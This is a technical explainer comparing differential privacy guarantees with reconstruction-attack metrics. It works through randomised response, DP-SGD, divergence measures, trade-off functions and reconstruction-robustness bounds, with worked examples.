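# Whether differential privacy and reconstruction metrics agree on what an adversary learns

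## What differential privacy promises and what a reconstruction attack does

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical property of procedures that publish information computed from personal data, such as a table of statistics or a trained machine-learning model. Such a procedure would produce any given output with nearly the same probability if one person's data were different. A designer can prove a limit on this change in probability, expressed as a number ε, before releasing anything. A reconstruction attack tries to rebuild a person's data from the published output. Researchers measure its success by, for instance, the share of secret answers recovered or the average error in a rebuilt photograph. Both ε and these measurements are ways to judge how much a release reveals about the people behind it.

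### The definition

A dataset is a collection of records, one per person. A record might hold someone's height, weight and age, or a labelled photograph. A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes the dataset and releases an output. In an example from *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, an analyst asks what fraction of the people in a dataset are over six feet tall. The mechanism computes the true fraction, adds random noise and releases the result. Because of the noise, the same dataset can produce many outputs, each with its own probability.

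Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so when δ = 0, the two probabilities lie within a factor e^ε of each other. That factor is 1 at ε = 0, where the output carries no information about anyone. It is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) put the useful range for hiding whether a person was in the data at ε near 1, with δ no larger than one over the number of records.

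Some authors define datasets that "differ in one record" as those where one record replaces another, and others as those where one dataset has an extra record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with parameter ε under the add-or-remove convention may have parameter 2ε under the replacement convention. Comparisons of published ε values therefore need to account for the convention behind each value.

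The δ term allows for rare failures, but even a small δ can permit serious exposure. Suppose a mechanism picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. It satisfies (0, 1/n)-DP because changing one record alters the output distribution by only 1/n, yet every run exposes somebody. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues used this example in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy, to show why small average differences between output distributions give poor protection. Designers therefore want δ well below 1/n.

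The definition of differential privacy implies that whatever anyone computes from the output, without going back to the dataset, carries the same guarantee as the output itself. This property is called post-processing. An attack is such a computation, so the bound holds regardless of the attacker's skill or computing power.

Differential privacy also composes. If each of k releases satisfies ε-DP, together they satisfy kε-DP, even when the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. This is why people call ε a privacy budget that queries use up.

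### One secret bit

Randomised response is a survey technique from the mid-twentieth century. An interviewer asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and the respondent privately flips a coin. If the first flip is heads, the respondent answers truthfully. If it is tails, the respondent flips again and tells the truth if the second flip is heads or lies if it is tails. OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* gives the ratio of truth to lie as 3 to 1, so the answer is true with probability 3/4.

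The mechanism reports 1 with probability 3/4 if the secret bit is 1 and with probability 1/4 if it is 0. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and by symmetry it is also 3 for a report of 0. Randomised response with these coins therefore satisfies ε-DP with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. For any other ε, the respondent reports the true bit with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

By Bayes' rule, an attacker's odds on the bit after seeing the report equal their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the report's probabilities under the two possible bits. Differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε, so the odds change by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction. Here they change by a factor of exactly 3.

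| Belief that the bit is 1 | Belief after a report of 1 | Belief after a report of 0 | Best guess is right, without the report | Best guess is right, with the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 87.5% | 43.8% | 70% | 75% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the report changes the attacker's odds by a factor of 3, as it does in every row. But this attacker was already 90% sure the bit was 1 and guesses 1 whatever the report is, so the report doesn't improve their accuracy. Even for a single bit, how far an output shifts beliefs and how much it helps someone guess are different quantities.

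The same example shows composition. If the respondent answers the same question five times with fresh coins, the combined parameter is 5 ln 3, and five matching answers multiply the odds by 243. A majority vote over the five reports recovers the bit about 90% of the time.

### What an attacker may want

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the dataset. This can do harm when the dataset covers a sensitive group, such as the patients of an abortion clinic. Dwork and colleagues, who call this attack "tracing", describe in their survey how researchers in 2008 combined a person's DNA with published gene frequencies to tell whether that person had taken part in a genetic study. In response, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust changed their rules on access to such statistics.

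In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and guesses the rest, for example a diagnosis from an age and an address. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to produce an exact or approximate copy of a record they don't have. Judging an approximate copy requires an error function, and choosing one is partly a policy decision. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) measure error in their image experiments as the average squared difference between pixels, but they point out that a reconstructed photograph with a legible licence plate may violate someone's privacy even if the background is wrong.

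Attribute inference is reconstruction by an attacker who already knows part of the record. A good enough reconstruction also reveals membership, as Balle and colleagues explain. An attacker who knows that the missing record is either z₀ or z₁ can run the reconstruction and pick the candidate closer to the result. If the reconstruction error is less than half the distance between z₀ and z₁, that candidate must be the right one. So a mechanism that defeats every test of this kind also defeats accurate reconstruction.

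Preventing reconstruction does not guarantee that membership stays private. Membership is one bit of information and a photograph contains many, so a release can reveal who took part without revealing their pictures. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a social network where membership is public and the harm lies in recovering private photos or messages. The designer of such a network's model might accept a much larger ε to make the model more accurate.

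Some inferences fall outside all three goals. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, readers learn something about every smoker they know, including those who weren't in it. Differential privacy permits this because the finding would have been much the same without any one participant.

### The informed adversary

What an attacker can do depends on what the attacker already knows. Research in this field usually assumes a strong attacker, called an informed adversary, who knows the mechanism, sees its output and has every record in the dataset except one. The adversary also has a prior for the missing record, which is a probability distribution over its possible values.

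People new to this assumption often object that someone with all the records but one has probably stolen the database already. Desfontaines took the objection seriously in the blog post *Differential privacy under partial knowledge* and tried to build a usable definition around attackers who know less. Composition was one property that failed. Suppose a referendum's organizers publish, without noise, the number of Yes votes and then the number of Yes votes excluding one named person. Each count looks harmless if the attacker is unsure about many of the votes, but subtracting one from the other reveals the named person's vote. Desfontaines came to think that the strong assumption is necessary for the properties people want from a privacy definition.

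There is also a positive argument for it. Let r stand for all the other records and o for the output. For each fixed r, ε-DP guarantees that

Pr[o | target's bit is 1, r] ≤ e^ε · Pr[o | target's bit is 0, r].

An attacker who does not know r has to average both sides of the inequality over its possible values. If the target's record is independent of the others, each value of r gets the same weight on both sides, so the inequality still holds after averaging. The factor e^ε therefore limits this attacker as well as one who knows r.

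Without independence, the weights differ and the argument fails. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, imagine a woman, Athena, whose identical twin is in the same database with an identical record. Changing Athena's bit also changes her twin's, so an observer's odds about her can change by a factor of up to e^(2ε), which is 9 at ε = ln 3. With n clones, the exponent is nε. An informed adversary who has the twin's record knows Athena's bit before seeing any output and learns nothing more about it, so the output can only change the beliefs of a less informed adversary.

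Cuff and Yu's *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) describes an extreme case in which every database entry is the same random bit and the curator releases a noisy average. With a thousand entries and ε = ln 3, DP requires noise with a scale of about 0.0009. The true average is either 0 or 1, so anyone can read the bit off the output.

Papers disagree about whether differential privacy assumes independent records. *Impact of Prior Knowledge and Data Correlation on Privacy Leakage* (2019) argues that protection against arbitrary prior knowledge holds only for independent records. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, argue that the definition needs no such assumption if it is read as a limit on cause and effect, meaning that changing the data point one person provides has a small effect on the output, however that person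 is related to the others. Any claim about how much an observer can infer does need an assumption. Both positions are therefore right, but about different claims. Reconstruction is a form of inference, so extending a bound for the informed adversary to attackers who know less requires the assumption.

### How a reconstruction attack led to the definition

Reconstruction attacks are older than differential privacy. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database that answers counting questions with some error. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result roughly as follows. Each of n people has identifying data, which the attacker knows, and one secret bit. The attacker asks how many people in a given subset have a secret bit of 1, and each answer is off by at most αn.

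In the simplest attack, the attacker asks how many people in each of the 2^n subsets have a secret bit of 1, then takes any string of n bits that fits every answer to within αn. If every answer is also within αn of the true count, this string is wrong for at most 4αn people. If it were wrong for more, then more than 2αn of the mistakes would go the same way, say a guess of 0 where the truth is 1. The attacker asked about exactly this group of people, and its true and guessed counts would differ by more than 2αn. That is impossible, because both counts lie within αn of the published answer. With errors of at most 5% of n, the attacker recovers at least 80% of the secret bits.

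Asking 2^n questions is infeasible for a large database, but Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack. It asks a number of random questions proportional to n and solves for the bits by linear programming. This attack needs more accurate answers than the 2^n-question attack, with errors well below √n, which is about the error expected from random sampling anyway. Cohen and colleagues quote the textbook summary that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

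That left the accuracy and the number of questions to adjust. Dwork and Nissim pursued the second in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* (2004), observing that it becomes realistic to allow fewer questions than there are records as databases grow. In 2006, Dwork and colleagues put both into a single definition. For one count, their method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at y is proportional to e^(−ε|y|). One person can change the count by at most 1, and shifting this density by 1 changes it by at most a factor of e^ε at any point, as ε-DP requires. The amount of noise does not depend on n, so a single count over a large population stays accurate.

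When n counts share a budget of ε, the simple composition rule leaves ε/n for each, so the noise on each grows to a scale of n/ε, far above the √n at which the efficient attack stops working. According to the survey by Dwork and colleagues, differential privacy with finer accounting needs less noise, about as much as any method needs to stop the known attacks.

The budget ε cannot be too small, either. If ε were far below 1/n, replacing all n records would barely change the output, and the release would be useless. Any informative release therefore leaks something, whereas designers in cryptography aim for negligible leakage.

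In 2018 the US Census Bureau carried out a large demonstration of a reconstruction attack, which motivated its decision to use differential privacy for 2020 census products.

### Private training, and what the attacker sees

Much of the recent work on reconstruction concerns machine-learning models. These models are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to its parameters on a small batch of examples, then moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the error. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) set out the differentially private version, DP-SGD, in which each training step has four parts.

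1. Sample. Put each training example into the batch with probability q.
2. Clip. Compute the gradient g of each example separately and shrink it, if necessary, to length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖).
3. Add noise. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Update. Divide by the batch size, multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters.

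With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.3 stays the same. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses that clipping must come before averaging, because only that order puts a fixed limit on what each example contributes. Adding or removing one example then changes the sum by at most C, and the noise added to the sum has a standard deviation of σ times C. Updating the model with the noisy gradient is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss.

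A privacy accountant is a procedure that adds up the privacy loss, ε, over the whole training run. Hayes and colleagues approximate ε as q√(T log(1/δ))/σ for T steps, so doubling the noise σ halves ε, and training for four times as long doubles it.

The standard analysis assumes that the attacker sees all T noisy gradients. Usually the developer publishes only the final model, but that model is a function of those gradients and the starting parameters, so the guarantee also covers it. In the simplest case, where every example takes part in every step, an informed adversary can recompute the clipped gradients of all the known examples and subtract them from the published sum, leaving the target's clipped gradient plus noise.

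Hayes and colleagues compared an attack on these gradients with an attack on the final model alone. At large ε, the gradient attack's errors were orders of magnitude smaller. But it began to work well only at ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs. At ε = 100, the factor e^ε has 44 digits, and the definition rules out practically nothing about membership. A better attack might have succeeded at a lower ε, so the failure of this one is weak evidence of safety. The gap between the ε at which the guarantee becomes this weak and the ε at which attacks succeed still matters to developers. The noise in DP-SGD often degrades a model's performance significantly, as *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes, and anyone who could justify a larger ε would get a better model.

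Differential privacy is defined by comparing two distributions of outputs, without reference to an attacker, a prior or an error function. A reconstruction metric, which compares a guess with a record, depends on all three. When does a good score on one imply a good score on the other?

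## Distances between output distributions and what each tells an attacker

Whether differential privacy and reconstruction metrics agree depends partly on what the privacy score measures. Let P and Q be the distributions of a mechanism's outputs on two neighbouring datasets. The parameter ε is one of several measures of how far apart P and Q are, and bounding each one limits a different aspect of what an attacker can do.

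A deliberately bad mechanism, called the lottery mechanism here, shows how much these distances can differ. It publishes the target's record with probability 0.001 and a blank page otherwise. If the target's record is z in one dataset and z′ in the other, P assigns probability 0.001 to z, Q assigns 0.001 to z′, and both assign 0.999 to the blank page.

### The largest likelihood ratio

With δ = 0, ε is the largest absolute value of ln(P(o)/Q(o)) over all outputs o. It limits how far any output can move an attacker's odds. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, describes the same guarantee from the perspective of a person deciding whether to contribute data. Whichever outputs that person considers bad, contributing changes the probability of a bad output by at most a factor of e^ε.

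For the lottery mechanism, the output z has probability 0.001 under P and zero under Q. The ratio is infinite, so no finite ε describes the mechanism. The ratio would still be infinite if the chance of publication were 10^−80. *Approximate Differential Privacy* (Wu, 2021) uses that number to explain the purpose of δ, which is to permit outputs that would identify the dataset with certainty but are too rare to worry about. With δ allowed, the lottery mechanism satisfies (0, 0.001)-DP.

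Gaussian noise also has an infinite pure ε. Suppose a mechanism releases a secret bit plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. At output y, the likelihood ratio of bit 1 to bit 0 is e^(y − 1/2), which grows without limit as y increases. But large values of y are rare, and no output proves that the bit was 1. An infinite ε can therefore describe both a mechanism that sometimes reveals the record and one that always leaves some doubt.

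A single (ε, δ) pair doesn't separate these cases either. Mironov points out that the guarantee may weaken gradually in the δ part of the distribution, which leaves some deniability, or it may collapse and expose the secret completely. The δ term is the probability left over after allowing for the factor of e^ε, so it can be smaller than the probability that the ratio exceeds e^ε. For example, when the bit is 1, the Gaussian mechanism's ratio exceeds e in 31% of runs, yet the mechanism satisfies (1, 0.127)-DP.

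### Total variation

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|.

Total variation (TV) limits membership inference. An attacker who answers "P" whenever the output falls in S is right with probability P(S) when P is true and wrong with probability Q(S) when Q is true. The attacker's advantage is the difference between these rates, and *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) uses total variation as the upper bound on that advantage for every attacker. If the two datasets are equally likely beforehand, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2.

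Differential privacy puts a ceiling on total variation. Let S be the event with the largest difference, and write p = P(S), q = Q(S) and t = p − q. The definition gives p ≤ e^ε q + δ. Applied to the complement of S with the datasets swapped, it also gives 1 − q ≤ e^ε(1 − p) + δ. Adding the two inequalities produces 1 + t ≤ e^ε(1 − t) + 2δ, which rearranges to

TV ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

*Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. With δ = 0, the ceiling is about 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.9999 at ε = 10. If members and non-members are equally likely, this means an attacker's accuracy is at most 73% at ε = 1 and 99.995% at ε = 10, so the guarantee allows near-perfect membership inference at ε = 10.

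A bound on total variation does not give a finite bound on ε. The lottery mechanism, for example, has a total variation of 0.001 and an infinite ε. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) notes that limiting total variation to η is the same as requiring (0, η)-DP. Because δ equals η in that guarantee, a mechanism can satisfy it and still expose a record completely with probability η.

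Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, argues that no choice of η makes this a good definition. For a dataset of n people, if η is at most 1/(2n), the mechanism is useless for the same reason as one with a tiny ε, because replacing all n records moves the output distribution by at most nη, which is no more than 1/2. If η is larger than 1/(2n), the earlier mechanism that publishes one random person's record satisfies the definition if it publishes only half the time.

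A mechanism that publishes each record independently with probability 0.001 exposes about a thousand people in every release from a dataset of a million, while the total variation distance stays at 0.001. Dwork and colleagues reject this as a "lottery" philosophy that sacrifices a few individuals each time.

In *Optimal Utility-Privacy Trade-off with Total Variation Distance as a Privacy Measure*, Rassouli and Gündüz (2018) defend a version of total variation that averages the distance between the attacker's beliefs before and after seeing the output. This measure limits the improvement in any inference attack with a bounded cost function. The lottery mechanism deserves its good score because an attacker with such a cost function gains very little from it on average. However, the average does not show how the loss is distributed among individuals.

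*Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) proposes recording total variation alongside ε and δ. This adds information because mechanisms with the same ε can have different total variations. At ε = 1, randomised response has a total variation of 0.46, the maximum for that ε, while a count with Laplace noise has a total variation of 0.39.

### Rényi and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Rényi divergence replaces the largest likelihood ratio with an average of its powers. For an order α greater than 1,

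D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is the average over outputs drawn from Q. Raising α gives more weight to rare, highly revealing outputs. As α goes to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. A mechanism satisfies Rényi DP of order α with parameter τ if D_α is at most τ for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

The quantity that describes the attacker is the same kind of average. Each output multiplies the attacker's odds by some factor, and Mironov shows that the average of that factor's α-th power is at most e^((α − 1)τ). For the Gaussian mechanism above, D_α = α/2, so the average squared factor is e, about 2.7, although individual factors can be arbitrarily large. A Rényi guarantee also implies (τ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-DP for any δ between 0 and 1.

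As α falls to 1, Rényi divergence becomes Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(P/Q) over outputs drawn from P. It measures how far, on average, the output moves the attacker's log-odds towards the truth. For randomised response with ε = 1, each report moves the log-odds by 1, but some reports are false and move them the wrong way, so the average movement towards the truth is 0.46.

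For the lottery mechanism, the KL divergence and every Rényi divergence of order above 1 are infinite. These divergences average over outputs, but they are infinite here because P gives positive probability to an output that is impossible under Q. An attacker who sees that output has proof that it came from P rather than Q. Rényi divergence is finite for Gaussian noise, so it distinguishes the two mechanisms, whereas pure ε is infinite for both.

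### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the output reduces an attacker's uncertainty about the record, on average. Uncertainty here means entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a known value. If Z is the record and O the output, then I(Z; O) = H(Z) − H(Z | O), where H(Z | O) is the average entropy that remains after the attacker sees the output.

With the lottery mechanism, a blank page leaves the record's entropy unchanged, and publishing the record, which happens with probability 0.001, reduces it to zero. The mutual information is therefore 0.001 times the record's entropy, or 1 bit for a record of 1,000 random bits.

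A mechanism that always publishes the first bit of the record also leaks 1 bit, but the other 999 stay hidden, so the attacker can recover the whole record only by extraordinary luck. The lottery reveals the whole record in one run out of a thousand. Mutual information doesn't distinguish these mechanisms, though it does give a lower bound on an attacker's average error through rate–distortion theory.

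Mutual information also depends on the prior. Suppose one person in a thousand has a certain disease, and a mechanism publishes the target's true status. The mutual information is only 0.011 bits, because most of the time the attacker learns what they already expected, but a patient who has the disease is completely exposed. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) proves that a small ε forces mutual information to be small, and gives an example in which the converse fails because mutual information goes to zero while ε goes to infinity.

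That example relies on a particular prior. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all distributions of the database, assuming that the attacker knows the other records. The resulting definition is equivalent to (ε, δ)-DP. Because the equivalence includes δ, a lottery with a small enough chance of publication still satisfies the definition.

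The entropy change in a single run can be misleading too. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, discuss a program whose secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. The program reports only whether the secret is 00. If it is not, the attacker's entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, because only 10 and 11 remain, and they are equally likely. The measured leakage is then −0.33 bits, even though the attacker has learned the first bit of the secret. The average leakage over all runs is 0.54 bits.

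### The trade-off function

The distances so far reduce P and Q to one number, or to one number per order. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses a whole curve instead. For an attacker testing whether the output came from P or Q, the trade-off function f(x) is the lowest false-negative rate that any test can reach with a false-positive rate of at most x. A mechanism satisfies f-DP if no test on any pair of neighbouring datasets does better than f.

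If the output carries no information, f(x) = 1 − x. For (ε, δ)-DP, the function consists of straight lines:

f(x) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε x, e^(−ε)(1 − δ − x)}.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who accepts false alarms 5% of the time misses at least 86% of true cases. For a Gaussian mechanism, the curve is

f(x) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − x) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and μ is the largest change one record can make to the true answer, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The attacker's task is then to tell a normal distribution centred on 0 from one centred on μ, from a single draw. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3, an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7%, which they call basically non-private.

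The curve also implies that an event with probability x on one dataset has probability at most 1 − f(x) on a neighbouring dataset. With μ = 1, an event of probability 10% can rise to 39%, a factor of about 4, while an event with a probability of one in a million can rise to 87 in a million. Pure DP would need a single factor large enough to cover both. If an attacker's baseline chance of reconstruction without the output is κ, the chance with the output is at most 1 − f(κ).

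Total variation is the largest value of 1 − f(x) − x, and f also determines the Rényi and KL divergences. This follows from a theorem that Dong and colleagues take from the statistician David Blackwell. If one pair of distributions is at least as hard to tell apart as another at every false-positive rate, then some randomised processing turns the easier pair into the harder one. Any distance that processing cannot increase is therefore at least as large for the easier pair, which has the lower f.

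The numbers can't always be turned back into the curve. Dong and colleagues compare randomised response at a given ε with Gaussian noise at μ = ε. Every Rényi divergence is larger for the Gaussian pair, which suggests that pair is easier to tell apart, yet for some values of ε the total variation is larger for randomised response. At ε = 1, an attacker with even prior odds guesses correctly 73% of the time against randomised response and 69% of the time against Gaussian noise. The Gaussian mechanism occasionally gives much stronger evidence, which raises the Rényi divergences but barely raises the success rate of a single guess.

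Reducing the curve to a number too early can greatly overstate the risk. Kulynych and colleagues examined the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, released with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10^−10. The upper limit on how far an attribute-inference attack can beat its baseline is more than 99 percentage points by a standard calculation from ε, 73 by a calculation based on Rényi DP, and 52 by their calculation from f.

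### Matching the measure to the harm

The table applies the measures to three mechanisms that protect a single bit. For mutual information, the bit is a fair coin.

| Measure | What it limits | Randomised response, ε = 1 | Gaussian noise, μ = 1 | Lottery, probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure ε | Change in log-odds from any output | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Total variation | Advantage in membership inference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.001 |
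| Rényi divergence, order 2 | Average squared change in odds | 0.74 | 1 | Infinite |
| KL divergence | Average change in log-odds | 0.46 | 0.5 | Infinite |
| Mutual information, in bits | Average loss of uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.001 |

Pure ε is a worst case over both outputs and pairs of datasets. Total variation and the Rényi and KL divergences also use the worst pair of datasets, but they sum or average over outputs. Mutual information averages over both outputs and possible records, unless it is maximised over priors.

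Expected squared error, a common reconstruction metric, also averages over both. Without any output, an attacker's best guess is the mean of the prior, and the expected error is the prior's variance. The lottery mechanism reduces the error to zero in one run out of a thousand and leaves it unchanged in the rest. Expected error therefore falls by only 0.1%, so by this metric the mechanism resists reconstruction almost perfectly.

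This conclusion is right for some harms. A marketing firm that wants rough income estimates for everyone gains almost nothing from the lottery, and average error describes its gain well. If an insurer uses the output to sort applicants into members and non-members of a patient registry, total variation limits how well it can do so, and total variation is also tiny here.

A leaked medical file or private photograph is different because one exposure does lasting damage, even if the other 999 runs reveal nothing. The attacker also knows when a record has been published, whereas someone who guesses correctly once in a thousand attempts usually cannot tell which guess was right. For harms like these, the infinite likelihood ratio is the more useful warning, provided that the designer also checks how often it occurs, because a chance of 10^−80 can be ignored but a chance of 0.001 is alarming in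 a database of a million people.

### Post-processing and composition

Post-processing the output cannot increase ε, the total variation, any of the divergences or the mutual information, and it cannot let an attacker get below the trade-off curve.

These distances behave less alike when a curator makes several releases. The pure parameters add up, and so do Rényi parameters of the same order. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) states the Rényi result for independent outputs, and Mironov proves it for mechanisms chosen in the light of earlier ones. Trade-off functions combine into a new trade-off function without loss. For Gaussian mechanisms, *Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (2022) gives the combined parameter of two releases as √(μ₁² + μ₂²), so a hundred releases with μ = 0.1 amount to one release with μ = 1.

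The (ε, δ) parameters also add up, but the sum overstates the loss. Dong and colleagues explain that, in general, no single pair describes the combined releases exactly. The accountants used with DP-SGD avoid this problem by tracking Rényi divergences or trade-off functions and converting to (ε, δ) at the end.

Mutual information is less reliable under composition. If the curator fixes the releases in advance and uses independent randomness, the total is at most the sum of the parts. That can fail if a later question depends on an earlier answer. For example, a first release might narrow a secret with 1,024 equally likely values to two candidates, which reveals 9 bits. A second release then states whether the secret is the first candidate. Under the original prior, that answer would reveal only 0.011 bits, because it would nearly always be no. Together the two releases reveal all 10 bits,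 although the parts sum to only 9.011.

Total variation composes, but the resulting bound can be loose. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues show that T releases, each with total variation Δ, have a combined total variation of at most 1 − (1 − Δ)^T. This bound is exact for the lottery mechanism, where the chance that the record has appeared is 63% after 1,000 independent runs. It is far too pessimistic for Gaussian noise. A release with μ = 0.1 has a total variation of 0.04, and after a hundred releases the bound is 0.98 while the true figure is 0.38. Someone who has recorded only the 0.04 must still use the bound, because the mechanism could be a lottery that exposes the record 4% of the time. This is another reason to use total variation alongside a finer measure rather than in place of one.

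### Metric privacy

Differential privacy protects the difference between any two values of a record equally. For locations this can be excessive, since a person may not mind revealing their city as long as their street stays hidden. Metric privacy lets the protection weaken with distance. In the definition used by Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*, with the scale ε written out, a mechanism must satisfy

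Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for all secrets x and x′ and every set S of outputs, where d is a distance between secrets.

Here ε is expressed per unit of distance. With ε = 0.01 per metre, the likelihood ratio is at most e between two places 100 metres apart and at most e^10 between places a kilometre apart. The same guarantee has ε = 10 if distance is measured in kilometres. Ordinary DP measures distance as the number of records in which two datasets differ, so its ε has no such unit, and comparing the two numbers directly is meaningless.

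Biswas and colleagues note that metric privacy may still protect well with ε in the hundreds. One of their mechanisms randomly rotates a training gradient, with d as the angle between two gradients. At ε = 300, the log-likelihood ratio between opposite gradients can reach 600, which would be a useless guarantee under pure DP. But in a space of 100,000 dimensions, the rotated gradient is usually almost perpendicular to the original, so the KL divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio, is only about 1.8.

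If the distance between secrets never exceeds some maximum, multiplying ε by that maximum gives a valid pure DP parameter for replacing one record, but the result may be as uninformative as the 600 above. Biswas and colleagues convert both kinds of mechanism to Rényi DP and then to (ε, δ), which puts their parameters on the same scale. They find that the converted parameters still do not reliably indicate resistance to reconstruction, and propose using Bayes capacity to measure it.

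## How differential privacy limits the chance of a successful reconstruction

A person whose record is in a dataset may care less about the distance between two output distributions than about the chance that an attacker recovers the record. Balle and colleagues turned that chance into a definition, reconstruction robustness (ReRo). The target's record is a random draw Z from the informed adversary's prior, and the adversary computes a guess R(o) from the mechanism's output o. An error function ℓ measures how far the guess is from the truth, and the attack succeeds if the error is at most a threshold η. The mechanism is (η, γ)-ReRo if

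Pr[ℓ(Z, R(o)) ≤ η] ≤ γ

for every set of known records and every attack R. The probability covers both the draw of the target and the mechanism's noise.

A value of γ means little without a comparison, because an attacker can also succeed by luck. The baseline κ is the best chance of success for someone who ignores the output and always makes the same guess:

κ = max over z₀ of Pr[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η].

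If the secret is a four-digit number on a licence plate, with all 10,000 numbers equally likely and only an exact match counting as success, κ is 1/10,000. If the secret is a height spread evenly between 150 and 190 cm and a guess within 2 cm counts, κ is 10%. Some researchers object to using a fixed guess as the baseline, but all the bounds below use one.

The definition assumes that the attacker knows the true prior. This is the cautious choice for a designer, because an attacker with the wrong prior can't do better than the best attack that uses the true one.

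### Three bounds

No attack on an ε-DP mechanism succeeds with probability above κe^ε. If the mechanism had run with some other record in the target's place, its output would carry no information about the target, and the attack would succeed with probability at most κ. Restoring the target's record can multiply the probability of any output, and therefore of success, by at most e^ε.

For (ε, δ)-DP, the bound becomes κe^ε + δ, and the δ term can dominate when the secret is hard to guess. With ε = 1, δ = 10^−5 and a random nine-digit secret, κe^ε is about three in a billion, but δ raises the bound to about one in 100,000. The bound has to be this high because a mechanism that publishes the record once in 100,000 runs would satisfy the same guarantee.

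For Rényi DP of order α with parameter τ, Balle and colleagues prove the bound

γ = (κe^τ)^((α − 1)/α).

It follows from Hölder's inequality, which limits the average of a product. Let P and Q be the output distributions with the target's record and with another record, and let S be an event with Q(S) = κ. Then P(S) is the average under Q of P/Q restricted to S, and Hölder's inequality gives

P(S) ≤ (E_Q[(P/Q)^α])^(1/α) · κ^((α − 1)/α).

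Rényi DP limits the first factor to e^((α − 1)τ/α), which gives the stated bound. As α goes to infinity, (α − 1)/α goes to 1 and the bound becomes κe^τ, as for pure DP.

The trade-off function f gives a bound of 1 − f(κ) on the chance of a successful reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues derived a version for DP-SGD from what they call the blow-up function, the highest probability an event can have under one distribution if its probability under the other is at most κ. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that this function is 1 − f and stated the result for any mechanism.

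These bounds differ for Gaussian noise with μ = 1. The pure DP bound gives no protection here. As already calculated from the curve, 1 − f(κ) limits the chance of success to 39% for a 10% baseline and 87 in a million for a baseline of one in a million. The Rényi bound is looser, allowing 52% and 116 in a million even with the best choice of α. Kaissis and colleagues explain that going through Rényi DP loses precision because it lacks the natural interpretation as a hypothesis test that reconstruction has.

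Under pure DP, the attacker's chance of success is at most κe^ε after every possible output, but the bounds for Rényi DP and Gaussian noise limit only the average chance over outputs. A rare output may therefore give an attacker a much better chance.

### Proof of the trade-off bound

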